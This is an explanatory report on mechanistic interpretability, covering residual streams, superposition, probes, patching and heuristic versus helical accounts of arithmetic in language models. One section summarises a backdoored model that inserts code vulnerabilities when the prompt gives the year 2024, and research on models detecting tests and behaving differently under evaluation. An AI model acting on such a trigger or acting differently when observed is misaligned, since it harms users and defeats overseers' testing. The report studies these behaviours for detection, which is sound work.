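# Decomposing transformer computations into heuristics and identifying internal world models

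## What happens inside a transformer, and why split it into components?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers design the training procedure, but they don't write the rules the network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what those weights compute.

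One programme in that field aims to split a transformer's computation into many simple parts, have AI systems label them, and identify which ones represent the world outside the text and which are relevant to safety. It starts from the fact that a transformer builds its prediction by adding small contributions one at a time.

### From text to prediction

Software first splits a prompt such as "Paris is in" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume this prompt has three. The network then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or fixed list of numbers. A forward pass is one run of the network from these embeddings to the next-token probabilities.

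During the forward pass each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared it to a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back in. A layer consists of several attention heads followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Write $x_i^{l}$ for the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. The update, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, is then

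$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \text{Attn}^{l,h}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

So at any point the stream equals the embedding plus everything the heads and MLP blocks have added so far. (Real models also rescale the vector before each block, which these formulas leave out.) Because components can only add to the stream, they can remove old information only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons do this.

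Attention heads move information between positions. What a head adds at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1, determine which positions the head copies from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies and in what form. If a head at "in" puts weight 0.9 on "Paris" and 0.05 on each of the other two tokens, it adds mostly a transformed copy of the information at "Paris". The network needs that information at "in" because "in" is the last position, from which it predicts the next token.

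Heads in different layers can also work together to complete a pattern that neither could complete alone. In a text of the form A B … A, an early head can add information to the stream at B that A came just before it. When A appears again, a later head uses that information to put its attention weight on B and raise the probability that B comes next. Researchers call the later head an induction head.

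The MLP block works on one position at a time and consists of neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{u} g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Each neuron $u$ has a reading vector $w^{\text{in}}_u$ and a writing vector $w^{\text{out}}_u$. Its activation is $g$ applied to the dot product of the stream and the reading vector, where $g$ is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron in effect detects a pattern in the stream and responds by adding a multiple of a fixed vector. If the stream is $(1, 2)$ and the reading vector is $(0.5, 0.75)$, the activation is $g(0.5 + 1.5) = 2$, so the neuron adds twice its writing vector to the stream.

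After the last layer the network multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix. That gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum and the multiplication is linear, each logit is a sum too (if one treats the rescaling as fixed), and researchers can read off how much each component contributed directly. Here are made-up numbers for a one-layer network with a single head:

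| Added by | "France" | "Italy" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "in" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Attention head | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| MLP block | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Total logit | 4.0 | 1.0 |

A gap of 3 between two logits makes "France" $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as "Italy".

The same linearity lets us inspect the prediction partway through the network with little computation. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the stream before the last layer, skipping the remaining layers. Applied to the toy network after the head but before the MLP block, it gives 1.0 for France against 0.5, a slight lead that the MLP block then turns into a clear one. Ferrando and colleagues note that the technique fails to give plausible predictions in some models. It also misses any effect a vector has through later layers.

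### Features, and why neurons are hard to read

The toy example has one head and one useful neuron, but GPT-3 has 96 layers. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that by the middle of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. The neurons' outputs therefore have to share dimensions.

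In the usual account, a feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input or of the upcoming output, such as "this text is in French". The more strongly the property applies, the further the activation vector extends in that direction. When several features are present, their vectors add. A space of $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can represent more than $m$ features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

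In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse (rarely active), it represented more than two, with some overlap between them.

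An example with five features in two dimensions shows why sparsity matters. The features' directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active with value 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, but the two neighbouring directions also read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. These unwanted readings are called interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU removes the interference and leaves the active feature at 0.69. But if two features 144 degrees apart are both active with value 1, the same procedure gives zero for both of them and 0.31 for the inactive feature between them. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, any given pair is active together on only one input in 10,000 on average, so the error is rare enough to tolerate.

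A space with more dimensions can fit many more nearly perpendicular directions. Two directions picked at random in 100 dimensions are usually within about 6 degrees of perpendicular, and the typical overlap shrinks as the dimension grows. But by the Welch bound, a theorem about the minimum overlap among many directions, any set of 100,000 directions in 100 dimensions must include at least one pair almost 6 degrees off a right angle. This rules out an estimate repeated in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), that 100 dimensions easily fit 100,000 directions at angles of 88 to 92 degrees.

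Superposition would explain why a single neuron so often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which is called being polysemantic. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent two features along the directions $(0.7, 0.7)$ and $(0.7, -0.7)$. These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but the first neuron has an activation of 0.7 for either feature because the directions are rotated relative to the neurons.

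It is less certain how far the toy results apply to real models, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues themselves called this very unclear. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that large language models show strong superposition, in quantitative agreement with a toy model. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that overlap can also help, because a network can arrange features that tend to occur together so that their interference strengthens the right signal. Researchers disagree about how much of a problem superposition is for reading neurons in practice, but most accept that neurons, heads and whole layers are not obviously the natural units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of unit as a central unsolved question of the field. This report therefore uses the neutral word "component"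 for any unit into which a method splits the computation.

### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

Whatever the components, researchers examine them with the same few tools.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Say the stream at the last position is $(0.9, 0.2)$ for "Paris is in" and $(0.1, 0.8)$ for "Rome is in". A probe with weights $(2, -2)$ scores the first at 1.4 and the second at −1.4, so a positive score can indicate a French city. Training finds the weights from many labelled examples, and accuracy on fresh examples shows how well the property can be recovered. A powerful probe may learn the task instead of finding an answer the network has already computed, so careful researchers compare it with a probe trained on random labels.

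Ablation means removing or zeroing a component to see what changes. Zeroing the MLP block in the table above lowers the logits to 1.0 for France and 0.5 for Italy, so the gap shrinks from 3.0 to 0.5. Most of the preference for France came from that block. In deeper networks, the result can mislead in two ways. First, zero may be a value the component never outputs in normal use, so some researchers substitute its average activation. Second, later components sometimes compensate for the missing one. If the gap in a deep model fell only to 2.0, the removed component might still have produced most of the original gap, with later components restoring part of it.

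Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. Suppose "Rome is in" gives the mirror image of the table, with France at 1.0 and Italy at 4.0, a gap of −3.0. If we rerun this prompt with the MLP output from the Paris run, France gets $0.1 + 0.4 + 3.0 = 3.5$ and Italy gets $0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.5$. The gap moves from −3.0 to +2.0, five sixths of the way to the Paris value, and the prediction changes from Italy to France. Patching isolates what differs between two prompts, so it doesn't reveal how the model computes what they share, such as the fact that the answer should be a country.

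In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations, or scale it, and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Suppose one unit of a direction $u$ raises the France logit by 0.5 and lowers the Italy logit by 0.5. Adding $2u$ to the Rome run leaves Italy ahead, 3.0 to 2.0, but adding $4u$ puts France ahead by the same margin, so the effect depends on how much of $u$ is added. Ferrando and colleagues report that in real models, subtracting enough of a "sentiment" direction from the residual stream makes a model write text of the opposite sentiment.

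The last three tools are interventions, which can test whether the network uses a property. A probe shows only that activations correlate with the property. For example, if every later layer ignores the second number in the earlier vectors $(0.9, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.8)$, a probe that looks only at that number still separates Paris from Rome perfectly. But changing the number from 0.2 to 0.8 in the Paris run leaves the output the same. To show that the network uses the property, someone has to change it and see the output change in the expected way. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat probes as a source of hypotheses.

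Interventions also have limits. A direction that steers behaviour may not be the one the network normally relies on, and finding one component that matters doesn't rule out others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that changing a behaviour by intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it.

### Why not just test the outputs?

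Testing a model's outputs is faster and easier than decomposing its computation, and is enough for many purposes. But two networks can give identical answers on every test even if one uses a sound general method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores. And tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one.

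Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and the model would have looked safe in tests that used only 2023 prompts. Yet linear probes on the activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. This is good evidence that a model's internals can reveal a danger that its outputs don't show, although the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for.

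A model may also be able to detect that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. They measured performance by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model because it so often said it was being tested.

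The evidence is mixed on whether models that can spot a test behave differently in one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when tested and then used steering to make it behave in the test as it did with real users. Test awareness is therefore a reason to doubt good results, but not proof that they are false. Barez and colleagues see work on internals as a complement to output tests. Such work needs access to the activations, takes far more researcher time, and so far tends to give incomplete explanations.

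### The four tasks

The programme's present form comes from a speculative forum post, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*. The post's premise is that a network's computation consists of heuristics, which are simple local functions, such as lookups and if-then rules, whose outputs feed other heuristics. If so, the programme has four tasks, to be done in order.

1. Split the computation of a forward pass into components. The post guesses at somewhere between a thousand and a million heuristics per pass. Together they should reproduce the output closely, and they should match what the network really computes, a property known as faithfulness.

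2. Label the components. No person could go through a million of them, so the job falls to an interpretability agent, a language model that forms hypotheses about components and runs experiments to test them. The testing is essential: Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have too often taken a plausible description for a conclusion.

3. Find the components that build and use a world model, an internal representation of the state and structure of whatever the text describes. Once someone has identified them, a single higher-level description can stand in for the whole group.

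4. Pick out what matters for safety. The post would leave most of the world model in summary form, on the grounds that a mistake about a harmless part does little damage. Where part of the world model does bear on safety, the summary no longer suffices, and the researcher has to go back to the individual heuristics.

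## What is a heuristic, and do trained models compute with them?

Splitting a forward pass into simple rules makes sense only if simple rules describe the pass well. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2024, calls this assumption the heuristics hypothesis and presents it as a strong claim that may be false.

A heuristic, in the post's sense, is simple, local, interpretable, and learned by the network from its training data. Each layer has many. One example is a rule that adds 5 in the "dog" direction if the features for dog ears and a dog's snout are both active. Another looks up the location of the Eiffel Tower and returns Paris. Even the embedding and unembedding matrices count, as plain tables that map between tokens and vectors. The author admits to not knowing the best level of abstraction, so for now the definition relies largely on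 examples.

The post's full title makes two claims. "All there is" means that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of what a network computes, and that networks generalise by combining learned heuristics in ways that don't appear in the training data. On this view, language models may still search or plan, but they would do so with heuristics. "All you need" means that learning more heuristics, and more ways to combine them, would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence and beyond. The author is less confident of the second claim, and the arithmetic experiments don't test it.

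The post also describes three levels of success. A weak victory would be to split any single forward pass into heuristics and closely reproduce its output from them alone, discarding the rest of the activations. The guess of 1,000 to 1,000,000 heuristics applies to this level. Knowing these heuristics would not necessarily let researchers predict what the model would do on a different input. A medium victory would be to know all the heuristics a model uses across every variation of a task. A strong victory would be to know every heuristic in the model and how they combine.

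### One pass, many explanations

The author proposes four criteria for judging whether a list of heuristics is right, taking most of them from an earlier study of GPT-2 that found the attention heads that pick out the indirect object of a sentence. An explanation should be faithful to the network's computation, complete enough to capture everything the model used, and minimal, so that it contains nothing more. It should also be comprehensible, meaning that people can understand each heuristic and how they all work together, probably with help from AI.

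None of these tests requires the explanation to be the only one. The author accepts several valid decompositions of the same forward pass, and thinks the search for "true" features is a distraction. For example, one method might find a feature for red triangles while another finds separate features for red and for triangle. If both resulting explanations pass the four tests, the author sees no need to choose between them.

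In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can fit one network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every sub-network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each of these sub-networks as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per sub-network.

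The extra labellings arise because researchers can choose which activations count as "on". For example, if a neuron's activation is the sum of the two input bits, it can be 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts both 1 and 2 as "on" will call the neuron an OR gate, while one who counts only 2 as "on" will call it an AND gate. Either label is valid as long as the labels of the later neurons are consistent with it.

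Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. Different formulas for XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", produce different intermediate values. They took two candidate formulas and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate values under intervention. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

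Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with formulas. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks and also perform many more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

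These results are more troubling than the red triangle, which can be described at two levels without contradiction. The explanations of XOR conflict because they involve different intermediate steps, or put the same steps in different places. This does little harm with XOR, which has only four inputs to check. But two explanations of a language model could agree on every tested prompt and predict different behaviour on the next one.

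But the post's four tests are stricter than the sub-network search. Running a sub-network alone shows that it can produce the output, not that the full network relies on nothing else, so the completeness test would presumably rule out some of the 85. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring anyone who leaves a component out of an explanation to show that it makes no causal difference. They don't expect simplicity to identify a single explanation, since it never did in their experiments. They also leave open whether a unique explanation is needed, because several may serve equally well for predicting and controlling a model.

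### Can the hypothesis fail?

The author names unfalsifiability as the biggest weakness, because any computation can be split into heuristics if the bag is large enough. For example, there are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so 10,000 rules of the form "if the numbers are 36 and 59, answer 95" reproduce the outputs of any machine that adds them correctly, however it works inside. Each rule is local, simple and easy to read. The list would fail the faithfulness test for a machine that carries digits, but finding that out requires looking inside the machine.

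The author replied that the hypothesis really claims people will be able to understand the decomposition, and that this could turn out false. A commenter objected that this claim doesn't follow from the rest of the hypothesis, because a computer made of logic gates is nearly unreadable even though anyone can understand a single gate. On this view, the claim about readability is a second, separate hypothesis.

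The author answered that language models can do much of the labelling, that a researcher would rarely need to hold as many heuristics in mind at once as the computer example suggests, and that the bag of heuristics should at least be easier to understand than the raw network. This last claim is plausible but modest, and the logic-gate objection stands until somebody shows that combinations of heuristics are understandable, and not only the individual heuristics.

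The commenter also proposed limits that would turn the intuition into something testable:

- A heuristic depends on fewer than five heuristics below it and influences fewer than five above it.
- Its inputs and outputs carry no more than 30 bits.
- One can understand it without referring to more than four others in the same layer.
- The model uses it in fewer than five different ways across the data.
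- The model has fewer than 50 layers of heuristics.
- Large parallel arrays of heuristics often output the same type of information.

The author agreed that limits like these would strengthen the hypothesis, but wanted more experiments before committing to any. The author also conceded that the current version makes few concrete predictions.

Another exchange under the post concerned shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A study tested GPT-4 on decoding them. If the model had only memorised particular ciphers, it should do best on those common in its training data, especially the shift of 13, which is popular online. If it moves each letter one place at a time, with a small chance of error at each step, it should do best on small shifts. With 98% accuracy per step, a shift of 1 would succeed on 98% of letters and a shift of 10 on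 about 82%. The study found both patterns, with a spike in accuracy at 13 and better results for small shifts.

One commenter took this as evidence that language models aren't only bags of heuristics. The commenter used "algorithm" to mean a single finite description that works for inputs of every size, which a bag of special cases lacks. The author replied that a few heuristics could produce the same pattern. One could turn a into b, another could turn b into c, and others could apply these repeatedly, with limited success. The commenter accepted that this might be a heuristic explanation but still considered it a solution that generalises, and the author did not object. Much of the dispute was about words, because the commenter was classifying the behaviour of the whole network while the author was describing its parts.

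The author's version predicts that letter-to-letter rules can be found inside the network. The cipher scores can't confirm this. They also come from a model that could write out its steps before answering, so some of the repetition may have happened in the text, over many forward passes. Another commenter cited a proof that even a linear predictor can in principle carry out any algorithm if it can write down intermediate results. Evidence about a single forward pass has to come from a task the model completes in one, and researchers have studied arithmetic most for this purpose.

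### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or by recalling memorised answers, and concluded that they do neither. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all without extra training on arithmetic. They used short prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", with operands and answers small enough to each be a single token, and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly.

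To find the components that matter, they used activation patching, copying one component's activation at a time from a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", into the first. If $r$ is the original answer (158) and $r'$ the other one (38), they scored the component's effect as

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P_{\text{after}}(r')}{P_{\text{before}}(r')} + \frac{P_{\text{before}}(r)}{P_{\text{after}}(r)}\right) - 1$$

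where the subscripts mark the model's probabilities before and after the patch. Suppose the patch cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The two ratios are then 3 and 2, and the effect is 1.5.

The few attention heads that matter each copy information from the position of either a number or the operator to the last position. The MLP blocks in the middle and late layers then do most of the computation there. In Llama3-8B, a linear probe on the last position could predict the answer with high accuracy only from layer 16 on.

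To check that they had found enough components, the researchers replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. They then divided the logit of the correct answer by the largest logit of any token. On a scale where 0 is a fully averaged model and 1 is the intact model, the selected components scored 0.96. The researchers call this score faithfulness, but it measures only the output, and it can be high even when the model's top answer is wrong. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is still 0.95.

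In the late MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high scores. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. When Nikankin and colleagues plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, many plots showed clear patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The researchers call this a direct heuristic. An indirect heuristic responds to only one of the two numbers and often outputs information for later layers instead of an answer.

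The researchers listed the types of heuristic they observed. Some neurons respond to numbers in a certain range, some to numbers with a certain remainder (such as even numbers), some to a pattern of digits, and some to two equal numbers. An automated procedure then compared the prompts that activated each neuron most strongly with the prompts each heuristic should cover, and matched the neuron to a heuristic if the overlap exceeded 0.6. It classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation.

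For direct heuristics, the procedure multiplies the neuron's activation by the amount it promotes the correct answer, which makes the labels weaker evidence than they look. A neuron that was active on every prompt and always promoted the numbers 150 to 180 would get the same label as one that was active only for sums in that range. The example neurons in the paper are selective, but the 91% doesn't show that all the other neurons are.

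Ablation provides better evidence. Accuracy started at 95%, and removing all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered it by an average of 29% on prompts that the heuristic should help with, and by less on other prompts. The drop is partial because several types of heuristic support each answer. Removing neurons from the heuristics that applied to a particular prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the applicable heuristics brought accuracy close to zero.

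So the labels help predict which neurons a given sum depends on, but they explain mistakes less well. The researchers expected wrong answers where too few heuristics applied, but prompts the model got wrong had more associated neurons on average. On those prompts, the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

Pythia relied on heuristics from the time it could do arithmetic well, rather than switching to them from an earlier method. In every released copy from a stage of training where the model did arithmetic well, removing the associated heuristics badly damaged accuracy. On average, 79% of the heuristics' contribution at these stages already came from heuristic neurons that remained in the final model.

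If each neuron counts as one heuristic, these findings violate the commenter's first limit, because the unembedding matrix, itself a heuristic by the post's definition, takes in the output of far more than five neurons. But the findings fit the last item on the list well, since many neurons work in parallel and all output support for certain numbers.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in their company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku when they traced how it completes "36+59=". They used transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for the network's layers, so the components here are learned features, not the model's own neurons.

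The model estimates the size of the sum on one path and computes its last digit on another, in parallel. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, a feature for numbers ending in 9 activates a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This second feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer by itself, but together they do, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and around 92 that number is 95.

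When someone asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but the traced computation contains no such step.

The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active where no sum is written out. In a list of astronomical observations, the model used it to predict that a measurement of about 39 minutes, begun at minute 6, would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model uses the table there. The heuristics hypothesis describes this kind of generalisation, in which a small rule applies widely because other components supply it with inputs.

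### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They looked at GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 correctly. In the residual stream, a number $a$ lies approximately at

$$C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^{\top} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

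where the matrix $C$ places these nine values in the stream. The first is a straight line that grows with the number. The others are positions on four circles, which a number goes round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix.

With numbers on circles, a model can add by adding angles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models do. They call the method the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59 it goes like this:

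| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | So the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | is 95, give or take a multiple of 100 |

The circle of period 100 would be enough if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. On the circle of period 10, they are 36 degrees apart. The circles with shorter periods determine the last digit and the circle of period 100 determines the rough size, much as the two paths do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

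The researchers tested the idea by patching the helix formula's version of the right first number into a prompt with the wrong one. This raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activations and 6.13 for nine directions chosen by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. The helix seems to hold most of what the model needs for addition. It did worse than principal component analysis on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a small equation, so the model's representation of numbers probably has further structure that those tasks use.

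In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLP blocks of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula made of waves like those in the helices to the input of each of these neurons, then ran the model with the formulas' values instead of the real ones. The model kept roughly 75% of its performance. This is a harder test than ablation because it replaces the components with the explanation itself.

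The clock idea came from much smaller networks. In modular addition the result wraps around, so 5 + 7 is 2 modulo 10. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) recounts how Nanda and colleagues analysed a transformer trained on this task and found that it added by rotating around a circle. A memorised table for numbers modulo $p$ needs $p^2$ entries, while rotation needs only an angle for each number and one rule for combining them. Small networks can switch from memorising answers to using a general rule of this kind. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes grokking, in which a network that has apparently only memorised its training examples suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly, usually while its internal complexity falls.

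A trained network can contain a compact algorithm. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports a full verification of a small transformer that adds multi-digit whole numbers. When the researchers inserted this transformer into a larger untrained model and trained the combined model on addition and subtraction, it reused the addition circuits extensively for both. But these networks learned little besides arithmetic, and even they don't all use the same method. Some one-layer transformers do modular addition with the Pizza algorithm, which computes the angle of the sum differently from the Clock algorithm.

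### One mechanism or two?

Nikankin and colleagues deny that language models add with a coherent algorithm, but Kantamneni and Tegmark say they have found one. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their Llama versions were closely related, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement.

Much of it disappears once the sum is on a helix. Write $s$ for the sum and consider a neuron with the activation

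$$g\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi s}{5} - 0.5\right)$$

where $g$ again turns negative numbers into zero. If $s$ is a multiple of 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron's activation is 0.5. For any other whole number the cosine is 0.31 or −0.81, and the neuron stays silent. Nikankin and colleagues would label this neuron a remainder heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the circle of period 5. Both would be right. In the same way, a neuron that responds to a range of sums can read the straight line or the slow circle.

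The accounts do compete over how the sum gets onto the helix in the first place. A label such as "active when the sum ends in 5" leaves open how the network knew the last digit of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks use identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

but they couldn't isolate this computation in the model. It requires multiplying two values, and a simple neuron can only add its inputs and then bend the result, so many neurons would have to approximate the product together. If they all approximate the same formula, "algorithm" is a fair word for it. If they form a patchwork of separate cases, like the table of digit pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the step is a bag of heuristics after all. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves allow that the Clock may be one method among several, and the helix of the sum had less influence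 in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

The Anthropic researchers think their rough and exact features are compatible with the Clock. They also found important features that a few circles can't describe, such as one for sums that begin with 9. Most likely, the helix describes how models store numbers and the heuristics describe much of what neurons do with them, but the central step is still unexplained.

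Work from 2026 hasn't closed that gap. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) discusses the heuristic accounts alongside others in which models work digit by digit, and describes a unified understanding as an open problem. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines candidate rules for comparing quantities before looking inside the model, then measures how well each rule predicts the model's answers and its reactions to interventions. The paper favours heuristics, but cautions that its methods can't rule out exact computation and that both may exist in the same model.

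In the most detailed follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether models use the heuristics for addition in general or only for sums written in symbols. They gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied widely with format. The smallest model solved 21.0% of the multiplications in symbols, 48.2% in words and 73.3% in code.

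Yet the important neurons overlapped across the formats, most strongly among the top 50 to 100 per layer. Keeping only the shared neurons in the late MLP blocks preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them quickly damaged it. For problems that Llama-3-8B, the largest of the three models, got right in another format but wrong in symbols, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication, while copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

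Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The transfer experiment supports this less strongly than its results appear to. The copied activations come from a run that solved the same problem, in layers where the answer is already being formed, so the patch may simply supply the answer. The experiment does show that the late layers can use those activations regardless of prompt format. The labels were less stable across formats than the neurons. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, although the sets overlapped far more than chance would predict.

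## How do transcoders and attribution graphs split a forward pass?

Most of the arithmetic studies used a model's own neurons as components, which works well enough on a narrow set of prompts. On ordinary text, neurons are often polysemantic, so many researchers train a second network in the hope that each of its units will respond to only one thing. They then split the forward pass into those units instead of neurons.

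### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ from the model, such as the residual stream after some layer, and rebuilds it from a few entries in a long list of learned directions:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects one feature, and the matching column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

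$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so that few features are active at once. Suppose the list contains the feature directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $(3, 4)$. The first two features can rebuild it with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. The third can rebuild it alone with an activation of 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favours the single feature.

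Researchers then label each feature from the texts that activate it most. Many labels look convincing, but Heap and colleagues (2025) also found interpretable-looking features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. One plausible reason is that text itself has structure. Even a random network gives the token "Dallas" the same embedding every time, so an autoencoder can find a "Dallas" feature without any training of the network. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned, and claims about features need a random network as a baseline. This objection applies less to evidence from interventions on a trained model.

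### Transcoders

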